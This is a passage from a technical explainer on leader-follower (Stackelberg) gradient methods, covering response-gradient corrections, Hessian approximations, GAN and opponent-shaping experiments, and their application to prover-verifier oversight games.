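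The formula breaks down without the penalty. If η = 0, the follower's Hessian is zero and has no inverse. The follower has no best response either, because it can increase xy without limit whenever x isn't zero. Fiez and colleagues use this game as an example of a degenerate case and suggest a small perturbation as the remedy. In practice, they add a damping term δI, a multiple of the identity matrix, to H before inverting it, which changes the correction to −Bᵀ(H + δI)⁻¹g_y. With δ = 0.5, the leader's direction in the degenerate game is y + 2x, and both eigenvalues are −1, so the pair converge without rotating.

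However, damping also weakens the correction when H is invertible. In the game with η = 0.5, damping of δ = 1 gives eigenvalues of −0.58 ± 0.81i. The leader and follower converge faster than with ordinary gradient descent, but they rotate again. With δ = 5000, the eigenvalues are almost exactly those of ordinary gradient descent.

### When the correction is zero

In the example, the correction equals x/η − y, the follower's best response minus its current position. The leader's direct gradient is y, so adding the correction gives x/η, the direct gradient the leader would have if the follower were already at its best response. In other zero-sum games this holds approximately. The correction is the first-order change in the leader's direct gradient if the follower took a Newton step, which would reach its best response if its loss were quadratic.

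In a zero-sum game, the correction Jᵀg_y is zero once the follower reaches a best response inside the range of allowed values. The follower's own gradient is zero there, and g_y is minus that gradient, so the correction vanishes however strongly the follower reacts. Economists know this as the envelope theorem, which lets one hold the optimiser's choice fixed when finding how an optimised value changes with an outside parameter.

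The correction therefore helps in zero-sum games only while the follower lags behind its best response. An alternative is to keep ordinary gradients and make the follower learn τ times as fast as the leader. The rotation in the example then disappears once τ reaches 4/η², which is 16 here. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) studies this approach for zero-sum games in general and finds that a finite ratio between the learning rates is enough for local convergence. The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is zero-sum, so its leading prover needs no correction if the estimator has fully adapted to an interior best response.

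In a general-sum game, the follower's own gradient is zero at its best response, but g_y usually isn't. Firm 1's response gradient of −15.33 comes entirely from the correction, even though firm 2 has fully adapted. Making the follower adapt faster therefore doesn't remove the need for the correction here, as was also true of the binary erasure channel.

### Provers that optimise each claim separately

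Because the prover-verifier game is general-sum, a leading verifier may need the correction even against a fully trained prover, depending on how the prover optimises. The argument here is derived from the loss definitions and is not a theorem from the papers discussed so far.

Suppose the prover can choose its message for each claim separately, for example by running a new search every time. Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts the claim after reading the message. The prover's loss is 1 − a. The verifier's loss is its probability of error, which is 1 − a for a true claim and a for a false one. At the prover's optimum, a small change to the message has no first-order effect on a. It therefore has none on the verifier's loss, which depends on the message only through a. So g_y = 0 and the correction vanishes for both true and false claims.

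The logarithmic losses of Anil and colleagues give the same result if the prover sends one definite message per claim, since the prover then affects both losses only by changing the verifier's probability of "yes". The worst-case losses of Hammond and Adam-Day also give the same result. A prover that can treat each claim separately minimizes the verifier's error on true claims and maximizes its error on false claims, with no tradeoff between the two.

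Text messages are discrete, so a prover cannot change one by an arbitrarily small amount. If one message is strictly the most convincing, it remains so after a small enough change to the verifier, so the best response doesn't change and the correction is again zero. But if two messages tie for most convincing, the verifier's loss has a kink, because lowering the score of one makes the prover switch to the other. Ties may be common late in training, since a verifier that keeps lowering its score for the most convincing false message will eventually bring it level with the next most convincing one.

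Except when there are ties, a designer facing such a prover does not need second derivatives, because the response gradient would point in the same direction as the verifier's ordinary gradient. The designer can freeze the verifier, search for the most convincing message for every training claim, and update the verifier with its ordinary gradient on the results, as in standard adversarial training. How well this works depends on the search, because the correction is zero only if the search has found the best message.

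#### The effect of a KL penalty

The correction returns if the prover's objective includes a KL penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model. The prover then stops before it has maximised acceptance, at the point where the penalty would cancel any further small gain. A small change in its behaviour there still affects a, and therefore the verifier's loss.

For a single claim, the correction can be written out exactly. Suppose the verifier accepts message i with probability vᵢ, and the prover minimises 1 − a plus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The prover's best response is to send message i with a probability pᵢ proportional to its reference probability times exp(vᵢ/β). The overall acceptance probability a is the average of the vᵢ, weighted by the pᵢ. Its total derivative with respect to vᵢ is

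pᵢ + pᵢ (vᵢ − a)/β

The first term is the direct effect and the second is the correction. Accepting a message more often makes the prover send it more often, which raises *a* if the message is more convincing than average and lowers *a* if it is less convincing.

For example, a false claim might have two possible messages, which the reference model sends equally often. The verifier accepts the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. With β = 0.3, the prover sends the first message 88 per cent of the time, and the verifier accepts the claim with probability 0.728.

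| | Direct effect on a | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the score of message 1 | 0.881 | +0.210 | 1.091 |
| Raising the score of message 2 | 0.119 | −0.210 | −0.091 |

The correction reverses the sign of the gradient for the second message. Because the claim is false, an ordinary gradient would lower the verifier's score for this message, but the response gradient raises it because a higher score draws the prover away from the more convincing message. Raising the second score from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the overall acceptance probability to 0.721.

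The decoy works only on a prover constrained by the KL penalty. At β = 0.1 the correction shrinks from 0.210 to 0.015, because the prover almost always sends the first message anyway. At β = 3 it is 0.050, because the penalty keeps the prover close to the reference model whatever the verifier does. A verifier that uses decoys may also do badly if the penalty applies only during training and an attacker can later optimise without it, because the verifier has learned to exploit a weakness that the attacker lacks. The soundness condition covers every prover, so ignoring the correction could be safer in this case.

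#### The effect of shared parameters

A language-model prover uses one set of weights for every claim, so its optimum may involve trade-offs between claims. At that optimum, the total acceptance probability over all claims doesn't change to first order when the weights change slightly. A small change that makes the prover more convincing on false claims must therefore make it less convincing on true ones by the same total amount. Both effects increase the verifier's loss, so g_y isn't zero. The verifier can benefit from changing its rule so that the prover devotes more of its capacity to true claims.

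Limited capacity makes these trade-offs larger. A network big enough to find the best message for nearly every claim comes close to optimising each message separately, so the correction should be small even though the weights are shared. The correction is exactly zero if the training claims are all true or all false, because the two players' losses are then either negatives of each other or identical.

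### Experiments with GANs

The main early tests of the response gradient on neural networks are the GAN experiments in the 2019 preprint by Fiez and colleagues. In these experiments, the generator leads, the discriminator follows, and the baseline is simultaneous gradient descent.

#### Learning a covariance matrix

In the simplest experiment, the generator must reproduce the covariance matrix Σ of d-dimensional Gaussian data. The generator multiplies random noise by a d × d matrix A, so its output has covariance AAᵀ. The discriminator is a quadratic function with a d × d matrix W. To get the leader's loss, multiply each entry of W by the matching entry of Σ − AAᵀ and add up the products. The follower's loss is minus this sum, plus a penalty of η/2 times the sum of the squared entries of W. At the equilibrium, AAᵀ = Σ and W = 0.

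Fiez and colleagues tested dimensions 3, 9 and 25 with exact gradients and η = d/5. They measured how far AAᵀ was from Σ and how far the symmetric part of W was from zero. In all three dimensions, the response gradient converged in fewer iterations, while simultaneous gradient descent cycled. The 2020 version reports the same outcome with a discriminator that learns twice as fast as the generator. Both papers report iterations rather than computing time, and each iteration takes more computation with the response gradient.

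This game closely resembles the two-number example. The follower's Hessian is η times the identity matrix, so inverting it, normally the hardest part of the computation, only requires dividing by η. Even at dimension 25, each player has only 625 parameters.

It differs from the example in that only the follower's loss includes the penalty, which makes the game general-sum. The correction therefore persists when the discriminator has fully adapted. At that point W = (Σ − AAᵀ)/η, and differentiating the losses shows that the correction equals the direct gradient, so the generator's total gradient doubles without changing direction. Some of the speed-up may come from these larger steps, and a simultaneous run with a higher learning rate for the generator would have helped to show how much.

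The correction also does not always remove the rotation entirely. In a one-dimensional version with a true variance of 1, equal learning rates and η = 1.8 (the value used for dimension 9), the eigenvalues near the equilibrium are −0.90 ± 1.79i with ordinary gradients and −2.01 ± 1.99i with the response gradient. The players still rotate with the response gradient, but they approach the equilibrium more than twice as fast. The 2020 paper claims only that the method mitigates rotation in this game.

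#### Mixtures of Gaussians

Two further experiments used small neural networks to imitate points drawn from several Gaussian clusters in the plane. The generator had two hidden layers of 32 neurons (roughly 1,700 parameters), and the discriminator had one such layer (roughly 130 parameters). Both players used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step, and the response gradient used damping of δ = 1.

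| | Diamond | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 4, at distance 1.5 from the centre | 8, at distance 1 from the centre |
| Variance of each cluster | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| GAN objective | Zero-sum | General-sum |
| Initial learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Simultaneous gradient descent | Close to the true distribution | Cycled and performed poorly for much of training |
| Response gradient | Close to the true distribution | Quickly came close to the true distribution |

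The diamond experiment shows no clear advantage for the response gradient. After 40,000 batches, both methods produced a good generator and a nearly optimal discriminator.

The response gradient did better in the circle experiment, but the two runs differed in their learning rates as well as in the correction. Fiez and colleagues say that simultaneous gradient descent did poorly until its learning rates had decayed enough to stabilise it. With the settings in their appendix, however, those rates fell by only about 0.6 per cent over 60,000 steps, which seems too little to explain the change. In the response-gradient run, the generator's learning rate fell by about 45 per cent over the same period, though this difference was small early in training, when the response gradient was already doing better. The task is also easier than the number of clusters suggests, because neighbouring centres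 are 0.77 apart and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.55, so the clusters overlap heavily.

Fiez and colleagues also examined what kind of equilibrium each run had reached. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium requires the follower's gradient and the leader's response gradient to be zero. The follower's Hessian and the second derivative of f₁(x, r(x)) must also be positive definite, so each player's loss curves upwards in every direction. The corresponding Nash condition replaces that second derivative with the leader's Hessian, computed with the follower held fixed.

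Adding −0.2x² to the leader's loss in the two-number example shows how these conditions differ. If y stayed at zero, the leader could lower its loss by moving x away from zero, so the resting point is not a Nash equilibrium. But the follower would respond with y = 2x, which makes the leader's loss 0.8x², so the resting point is a Stackelberg equilibrium. Ordinary simultaneous gradients also converge to it, since their eigenvalues have a real part of −0.05.

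In the diamond experiment, both methods also seem to have ended near points that satisfied the Stackelberg conditions but not the Nash ones. In the circle experiment, simultaneous gradient descent appeared to reach a Nash equilibrium, while the response gradient reached a Stackelberg equilibrium that was not a Nash equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues conclude that GAN training need not aim only for Nash equilibria. They base this on the six largest and six smallest eigenvalues of each matrix at the end of training. They included the damping when calculating the Stackelberg condition, so the test applies to a slightly modified game.

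#### Handwritten digits

In their largest experiment, Fiez and colleagues trained a standard convolutional GAN on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After 2,900 batches of 256 images, the generator produced realistic digits, whether it was trained on only zeros and ones or on all ten digits. To apply the inverse Hessian, they used five iterations of an approximate solver, starting each time from the previous solution. Their stated aim was to show that second derivatives and an inverse are not an insurmountable problem for networks with millions of parameters.

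The experiment supports that claim about feasibility, but it gives little evidence about whether the correction helped. The preprint reports no comparison with ordinary training on MNIST. The damping was also δ = 5000, which Fiez and colleagues chose by scaling up the value from the Gaussian experiments in proportion to the size of the discriminator. In any direction where the discriminator's curvature is much smaller than 5000, this nearly replaces the inverse Hessian with multiplication by 0.0002. The leader would then use almost no information about the follower's curvature, and its update would be close to an ordinary gradient step unless the remaining factors were very large. The preprint doesn't report the size of the curvature on this task.

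## How can that gradient be approximated without inverting a matrix?

The response gradient, g_x − Bᵀ H⁻¹ g_y, contains the inverse of the follower's Hessian, which is too large to compute for most neural networks. The leader can instead approximate the vector w = H⁻¹ g_y, or the whole correction, in several ways. The methods differ in accuracy and in the information they require about the follower.

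### Multiplying by the Hessian

Most of the methods rely on Hessian-vector products. For any vector v, the product Hv is the rate at which the follower's gradient changes as y moves in the direction v. Automatic differentiation software can compute Hv without building H. It takes the dot product of the follower's gradient with v, which is a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to y. Differentiating the same number with respect to x gives Bᵀv, the other product in the formula.

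A Hessian-vector product takes about as much time and memory as a few ordinary gradients. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 1.5 gradient steps for the whole product H⁻¹g_y, but this probably refers to one multiplication by H, since the paper's solver uses up to 50 of those.

### Conjugate gradient

Conjugate gradient solves H w = g_y by improving a guess for w. It starts with w = 0 and sets two other vectors, r and p, equal to g_y. The vector r is the part of g_y that Hw does not yet match, and p is the direction of the next change to w. Each iteration has four steps:

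1. Compute q = Hp.
2. Set a = (r·r)/(p·q), and add a p to w.
3. Set r′ = r − a q.
4. Replace p with r′ + [(r′·r′)/(r·r)] p, and r with r′.

The method needs one Hessian-vector product per iteration and stores four vectors of length n. With exact arithmetic it would reach the solution in at most n iterations, but in practice it stops much earlier. Its error after k iterations is at most 2[(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)]ᵏ times the initial error, where κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature in H to the smallest. Guaranteeing an error below 1 per cent of the initial error takes 27 iterations if κ = 100 and 265 if κ = 10,000.

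The bound assumes that H is positive definite. During training, the follower may be at a point where some curvatures are zero or negative. Then p·q can also be zero or negative, and the second step fails. Rounding errors also build up when κ is large. Prakash and colleagues compared solvers on 100 small neural networks and found that conjugate gradient's mean error lay outside its interquartile range, which suggests that a few runs went badly wrong. They blame this instability for the disappointing results of earlier reinforcement learning work that used the response gradient.

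Damping replaces H with H + δI, which brings the condition number closer to 1 and makes the problem easier. This probably explains why Fiez and colleagues needed only five iterations on handwritten digits, where the damping was very heavy.

### Sampling a few columns

Prakash and colleagues use the Nyström method instead of an iterative solver. It picks q of the follower's n parameters at random and computes the corresponding columns of H, at a cost of one Hessian-vector product each. If C is the n × q matrix of these columns and W is the q × q block of H for the chosen parameters, the approximation is H ≈ C W⁺ Cᵀ, where W⁺ is a form of inverse that exists even if W is singular. Adding damping and rearranging gives

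(H + δI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/δ) I − (1/δ²) C (W + CᵀC/δ)⁻¹ Cᵀ.

The only matrix left to invert is q × q. In the comparison on small networks, q was between 1 and 8. The method requires storing q columns of length n, and its computation does not grow with the condition number.

The approximation is best when a few columns capture most of the curvature. Suppose one follower parameter has a curvature of 1000, all the others have a curvature of 1, and the parameters do not interact. If δ = 50 and the sample includes the first parameter's column, the method multiplies that component of g_y by 1/1050, close to the exact 1/1000. It multiplies every other component by 1/50 instead of 1, which makes the correction fifty times too small for those parameters.

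This example resembles real networks. Prakash and colleagues note that their curvatures mostly cluster around zero, with a few large outliers. They chose δ = 50, which they describe as modest compared with the 500 and 10,000 used in earlier experiments with conjugate gradient. But in every direction with a curvature well below 50, the leader uses about 0.02 in place of the inverse. They also clip the result to prevent very large steps, and cite an earlier finding that replacing the inverse Hessian with a rescaled identity matrix worked as well as conjugate gradient. The success of a damped method is therefore weak evidence that the follower's curvature matters, because much of the benefit might come from simply including Bᵀg_y at roughly the right scale.

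The paper's theorem does not explain why a handful of columns should be enough. It requires a number of columns proportional to p/(ε/2)⁴, where ε is the desired accuracy and the paper defines p as the number of rows in H. Taken literally, this can be more columns than exist.

### Truncated series and unrolling

A matrix inverse can also be written as an infinite sum. If α is positive and smaller than 2 divided by the largest curvature, and H is positive definite, then

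H⁻¹ = α [ I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + … ].

A truncated series (often called a Neumann series) keeps the first K terms. The leader starts with two vectors, v and s, both equal to g_y. Then, K − 1 times, it replaces v with v − αHv and adds the new v to s. The estimate of w is αs. This method takes K − 1 Hessian-vector products, stores only two or three vectors, and involves no division that could fail.

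In a direction with curvature h, the relative error after K terms is (1 − αh)ᴷ, so convergence is slow in flat directions. If α is 1 divided by the largest curvature, an error below 1 per cent takes 459 terms when κ = 100 and about 46,000 when κ = 10,000, far more than conjugate gradient needs.

Unrolling leads to the same sum by a different route. The leader simulates K gradient steps by the follower,

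yⱼ₊₁ = yⱼ − α ∇_y f₂(x, yⱼ),

starting from the follower's current parameters y₀, and treats f₁(x, y_K) as its loss. Let Jⱼ be the derivative of yⱼ with respect to x. The starting point does not depend on x, so J₀ = 0. Differentiating the update gives

Jⱼ₊₁ = (I − αH) Jⱼ − αB.

If the follower's loss is quadratic, H and B are the same at every step, and applying this rule K times gives

J_K = −α [ I + (I − αH) + … + (I − αH)ᴷ⁻¹ ] B.

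The exact response Jacobian is −H⁻¹B. Unrolling replaces H⁻¹ with the truncated series α Σⱼ (I − αH)ʲ, where j runs from 0 to K − 1.

In the two-number game of the previous section, H = 0.5, so its exact inverse is 2. With α = 0.5, unrolling gives the following values.

| Simulated steps K | Value used in place of H⁻¹ | Share of the exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 76% |
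| 20 | 1.99 | more than 99% |

For a neural network, H changes along the path, so the two methods no longer give the same result. The truncated series uses H at a single point, whereas unrolling uses its value at each simulated step. To differentiate backwards through those steps, the leader has to store the follower's parameters at each one, so memory grows in proportion to K. Prakash and colleagues list this memory growth and instability as drawbacks of unrolling.

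The values in the table are errors only if the follower reaches its best response. If it takes five steps and stops, the five-step derivative is the correct one, and the exact inverse overstates the follower's reaction. The difference is largest in flat directions, because a follower cannot move far along a gentle slope in K steps. As h approaches zero, 1/h grows without limit, but the unrolled value approaches αK.

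#### What differentiating adds

A leader could also simulate the follower's steps and then use its ordinary gradient at the end point, without differentiating through them. The two-number game shows the difference. Let s = (1 − αH)ᴷ, the fraction of the follower's initial distance from its best response that remains after K steps. The leader's direction is

- s y + (1 − s) 2x if it only simulates the steps
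- s² y + (1 − s²) 2x if it also differentiates through them.

In both cases the aim is the direction 2x, which does not depend on the follower's current position and so causes no rotation. With K = 5, the weight on y falls to 24 per cent if the leader only simulates the follower's steps and to 6 per cent if it differentiates through them.

The correction is the difference between the two lines, s(1 − s)(2x − y). It is zero at K = 0, because the follower has not reacted, and peaks at K = 2. It then tends to zero as K grows, because this game is zero-sum and the correction vanishes at the follower's best response. Longer unrolling in a zero-sum game therefore works mostly by moving the follower, and the derivative matters mainly for the first few steps.

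### Unrolled GANs

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues applied unrolling to image generators. Before each generator update, they simulated up to 10 discriminator steps (20 in one experiment) and differentiated through them. They then discarded the simulated steps and updated the discriminator with one ordinary step from its current parameters.

Differentiating through the discriminator's steps was meant to prevent mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the image that the discriminator rates most highly, so each ordinary update moves it slightly towards collapse. When the gradient includes the discriminator's steps, the update also accounts for how the discriminator will learn to reject whatever the generator produces too often.

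On eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle, the standard GAN moved from cluster to cluster, covering only one at a time. With ten simulated discriminator steps, it soon covered all eight. Metz and colleagues also gave the generator the simulated discriminator without differentiating through the simulation, and the full method worked better. Unlike the experiments of Fiez and colleagues, this comparison separates the effect of the correction from that of a better-trained discriminator.

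Their larger tests measured the diversity of the generated images. One dataset combined three handwritten digits in each image, giving 1,000 possible combinations. Another contained randomly coloured digits, and they measured the mismatch between the real and generated colours. On the last, a set of small photographs called CIFAR-10, they searched for the generator's closest match to each training image.

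| | 0 steps | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit combinations produced, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| Digit combinations produced, discriminator half the generator's size | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |
| Colour mismatch, quarter-size layers (lower is better) | 0.073 | 0.142 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Colour mismatch, full-size layers (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
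| Error of closest match to CIFAR-10 images | 0.0231 | 0.0195 | 0.0200 | 0.0181 |

Five or ten steps usually gave better results than none, but a single step made things worse in three of the five rows. Metz and colleagues suspect that it introduced oscillations. The gains were largest when the discriminator was weak. On the digit combinations, they saw gains only after shrinking the networks, because reasonably sized GANs covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. On CIFAR-10 there was no visible difference in image quality. The computation needed for a generator update grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps, so these figures do not show which method is better for a fixed amount of computing.

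### LOLA, a one-step look-ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced a method known as LOLA, which simulates a single step. In the notation used so far, the leader's loss is f₁(x, y − α ∇_y f₂(x, y)). To first order in α, its gradient is

g_x − α M ∇_y f₂ − α Bᵀ g_y,

where M contains the mixed second derivatives of the leader's loss. The middle term accounts for the follower's movement and the last one for the leader's influence on that movement. The original method left out the middle term to concentrate on influence. At the follower's best response that term is zero anyway, and what remains is the response gradient with H⁻¹ replaced by α.

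LOLA became known for its results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game where each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Ordinary gradient learners mostly end up defecting. LOLA learners cooperated by arriving at tit-for-tat, in which each player usually copies the other's last move. The basic method needs the opponent's loss and parameters. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes two extensions from the original LOLA work. One estimates the gradients from sampled play, and the other infers the opponent's parameters from its behaviour.

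#### Where LOLA comes to rest

A LOLA leader stops when g_x = α Bᵀ g_y, whereas a Stackelberg leader stops when g_x = Bᵀ H⁻¹ g_y. The two conditions differ unless α Bᵀ g_y = Bᵀ H⁻¹ g_y. In the market with two firms, H = 2, so H⁻¹ = 0.5. If firm 1 uses LOLA and firm 2 follows its ordinary gradient, firm 1 settles at an output of 46/(1.5 − α).

| Look-ahead rate α | Output of firm 1 | Profit of firm 1 |
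|---|---|---|
| 0 (the Nash equilibrium) | 30.67 | 940 |
| 0.1 | 32.86 | 972 |
| 0.25 | 36.80 | 1016 |
| 0.5 (the Stackelberg equilibrium) | 46.00 | 1058 |
| 0.75 | 61.33 | 940 |

At α = 0.75, firm 1 overestimates how much firm 2 will cut back, and earns no more than if it had not tried to lead. *COLA* (2022) notes that α is the learning rate the leader assumes, which may differ from the follower's real one. Even if the leader uses the real rate, training settles at the wrong point, because a follower that keeps taking small steps eventually moves much further than a single step would take it.

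Fiez and colleagues make the same point in general terms and show that replacing α with the inverse Hessian turns LOLA into their own update. The problem is milder in zero-sum games, where g_y is zero whenever the follower's gradient is zero. In these games LOLA has the same fixed points as ordinary gradient descent, although it may approach them differently.

#### Stable opponent shaping

LOLA can also fail when both players use it, because each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner that will give way. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues illustrate this in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) with two riders on a tandem, facing opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, and their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. The squared term is small when the riders move together, and the other term rewards each for pedalling forwards. Ordinary gradient descent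 stops at any point where x + y = 1. If both riders use LOLA with α = 0.1, they settle at x + y = 1.33. Starting from equal positions, each ends with a loss of 0.44 rather than 0. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant and prove that it leaves both riders worse off for any α.

If only one rider uses LOLA, the assumption is correct. The other rider backs down, and the first rider's loss falls without limit. A designer who assigns the leader and follower roles can avoid the conflict by giving the correction only to the leader.

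Letcher and colleagues instead change the method so that every player can use it safely. They begin with LookAhead, an older method that predicts the opponent's step but treats it as fixed when differentiating. This removes the influence term, −αBᵀg_y for the first player, and with it the source of arrogance. Their method, stable opponent shaping, then adds the influence term back with a weight p between 0 and 1. Two rules set p at every update, and the smaller value applies:

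- If the influence term points against the LookAhead direction, p is small enough that the combined update still makes some progress in that direction.
- If the length of the players' combined ordinary gradient falls below a threshold, p equals the square of that length.

The second rule switches off the influence term as the players approach a point where their ordinary gradients are both zero, so they can settle there, which LOLA players often cannot. Letcher and colleagues report that the method still learned tit-for-tat as well as LOLA did, while LookAhead alone mostly defected. The influence term acts early in training, when it can still affect which resting point the players reach.

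Stable opponent shaping does not generally settle at a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the leader's ordinary gradient is usually not zero there. In the market it would settle at the Nash output of 30.67 rather than 46. In the prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues, a complete and sound protocol is also a Nash equilibrium, so nothing in the method would move the players away from it. But the influence term also fades near the equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, which a leading verifier is supposed to escape.

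### Penalties instead of second derivatives

A different family of bilevel methods uses only first derivatives. These methods rewrite the leader's problem as a constrained one, in which the leader picks both x and y but y must be a best response:

minimise f₁(x, y) subject to f₂(x, y) ≤ V(x),

where V(x) is the lowest loss the follower can achieve against x. This V is the follower's value function. A penalty method drops the constraint and charges for violating it, by minimising

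f₁(x, y) + λ [ f₂(x, y) − V(x) ]

with a large λ. The algorithm keeps two copies of the follower, y and z. For each leader step:

1. Train z on the follower's own loss, f₂(x, z), for several gradient steps.
2. Train y on f₂(x, y) + f₁(x, y)/λ for several gradient steps.
3. Update the leader: x ← x − η { ∇_x f₁(x, y) + λ [ ∇_x f₂(x, y) − ∇_x f₂(x, z) ] }.

The copy z approximates the best response, so f₂(x, z) estimates V(x). By the envelope theorem, the leader can differentiate V(x) while holding z fixed, so no second derivatives appear. The copy y is trained with a slight bias in the leader's favour, which moves it away from z by about −H⁻¹g_y/λ. Training y therefore applies the inverse Hessian without computing it explicitly. Subtracting the two gradients in step 3 and multiplying by λ then gives approximately −BᵀH⁻¹g_y.

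At the Nash equilibrium of the market, firm 1's exact response gradient is −15.33. The penalty method gives −15.33 × (1 + 1/λ), which is −16.87 for λ = 10 and −15.49 for λ = 100. A larger λ reduces this bias but magnifies any error in training the copies. If z is off by 0.1 units and λ = 100, the leader's gradient is off by 10. A larger λ also magnifies the noise in gradients estimated from random samples.

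If the verifier leads, z would be a copy of the prover trained on its usual reward, and y would be a copy that also gets a small reward for lowering the verifier's loss. The verifier would learn from the difference between them. In a zero-sum game, the extra reward only rescales the follower's loss, so the two copies coincide and the correction is zero, as it should be.

The bias in y matters more if the follower has several best responses, because the method then picks the one that suits the leader best. Hammond and Adam-Day instead assume the one that is worst for the leader when they define equilibria with several followers, and a designer worried about an untrustworthy prover has good reason to do the same. A verifier trained with this penalty could look safe only because the method broke ties in its favour.

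Another possible penalty is the squared length of the follower's gradient at y, which is zero at a best response. This avoids the second copy, but differentiating the penalty requires Hessian-vector products again, and the penalty is also zero at the follower's maxima and saddle points.

### Holding still while the follower learns

All the methods so far need the follower's loss, and usually its parameters as well. Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2024), in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, developed a method, Hi-C, for leaders that have neither. It requires only that the leader can measure its own loss after the follower has adapted. Written for losses, one leader step is:

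1. For each leader parameter, choose a sign Δᵢ of +1 or −1 at random, and set x̃ = x + cΔ, where c is a small number.
2. Hold x̃ fixed for k rounds while the follower learns, and call its final strategy ỹ.
3. Measure the single number f₁(x̃, ỹ).
4. Update every parameter: xᵢ ← xᵢ − η f₁(x̃, ỹ)/(cΔᵢ).

If k is large enough, ỹ is close to the best response r(x̃). The measured loss then includes the follower's reaction, and the average of f₁(x̃, ỹ)/(cΔᵢ) over the random signs is approximately the i-th component of the response gradient. The other parameters' contributions average to zero because their signs are independent of Δᵢ.

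Individual estimates can be far from the average. At the market's Nash equilibrium with c = 1, one sign gives −955 and the other +925. Their average is the correct −15.33, but a single step is almost entirely noise. Loftin and colleagues suggest subtracting a baseline, such as the leader's payoff against the follower's previous strategy. With a baseline of −940, the loss at the unperturbed output, the two estimates become −14.8 and −15.8.

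A baseline does not remove the noise from changing many parameters at once. Each commitment gives the leader only one number, from which it must estimate a slope for every parameter. Even if that number is exact, the gradient estimate for a leader with m parameters is typically √m times as long as the true gradient, or 1,000 times as long for a million parameters. The leader must then average over about as many commitments as it has parameters, or take correspondingly small steps.

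The update also divides the follower's remaining error by c, so a smaller c magnifies that error. In the market, if firm 2 is still 0.1 units from its best response, the gradient estimate is off by about 3 when c = 1 and by about 31 when c = 0.1. As the leader reduces c to make the estimate more accurate, it must give the follower more rounds to adjust. Loftin and colleagues calculate how many rounds are needed when the follower takes gradient steps on a loss that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of leader steps. For their own test market, suppose the follower is never more than 50 units from its best response and its error relative to c must shrink as 1/n, where n is the leader's step number. Their formula then gives 36 rounds for the first leader step and 135 for the thousandth.

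That test market is similar to the one in the first section, with costs of 1 for both firms and a price of 50 minus total output. Over 32 runs, the leader converged to the Stackelberg output of 24.5 and the follower to 12.25. Because each player controls a single number, the test checks the theory but isn't evidence about neural networks. Loftin and colleagues expect their updates to need much less computation than the exact formula, but leave open whether this makes up for the extra samples.

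This approach is attractive for an oversight game because the prover can be a black box that its owner trains by any method. The leader measures how the prover actually responds, so no assumed learning rate or damped Hessian biases the estimate. But each estimate requires retraining the prover.

### Comparing the methods

In the table, n is the number of follower parameters. The resource requirements exclude the follower's ordinary training but include any extra training a method requires for each leader step.

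| Method | What the leader needs from the follower | Cost per leader step | Extra memory | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient, k iterations | Loss, parameters and second derivatives | k Hessian-vector products | About 4n numbers | Damping and early stopping; can fail if H is badly conditioned |
| Nyström, q columns | The same | q Hessian-vector products | About qn numbers | Damping; ignores curvature that the sampled columns miss |
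| Truncated series, K terms | The same | K − 1 Hessian-vector products | 2n to 3n numbers | Understates the response in flat directions |
| Unrolling, K steps | Loss, parameters and learning rule | K simulated steps and a backward pass through them | About Kn numbers | Ignores everything after step K |
| LOLA | Loss and parameters, or a model of them | One or two products with mixed second derivatives | About n numbers | Replaces H⁻¹ with an assumed learning rate |
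| Stable opponent shaping | The same as LOLA | Slightly more than LOLA | About n numbers | Returns to the resting points of ordinary gradient descent |
| Penalty, strength λ | Loss and its first derivatives | Training two copies of the follower | About n numbers for the second copy | Proportional to 1/λ; resolves ties in the leader's favour |
| Commitment, k rounds | Only its behaviour after it adapts | k rounds of follower training | Almost none | The follower's remaining error divided by c; very noisy for large leaders |

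## When do these updates converge, and what breaks the guarantees?

Even an exact response gradient gives the leader only the direction of its next update. Whether repeated updates converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium depends mostly on the follower's loss, particularly its curvature and whether it has one minimum or several.

### The differential Stackelberg equilibrium

F(x) = f₁(x, r(x)) is the leader's loss once the follower has responded, and S is the matrix of its second derivatives. As in the GAN experiments, a differential Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair at which the follower's gradient and the response gradient are zero and both H and S are positive definite. Fiez and colleagues introduced the concept, although their printed definition omits the condition on H. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023)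 lists all four conditions.

The definition assumes that the follower has a smooth best response. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) show in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that it may not, even when the losses are smooth. In one of their examples, the leader picks x between −1 and 1 to minimise 0.2xy − cos y, and the follower picks y between −2π and 2π to maximise it. At x = 0, the follower's two best replies are −π and π, and the leader's loss is 1. If x moves in either direction, the follower chooses the reply that makes 0.2xy positive, so the leader's loss rises. The leader's best choice is therefore x = 0. Its gradient there is 0.2y, or about ±0.63, so a method that stops only where gradients vanish will not stop at this solution.

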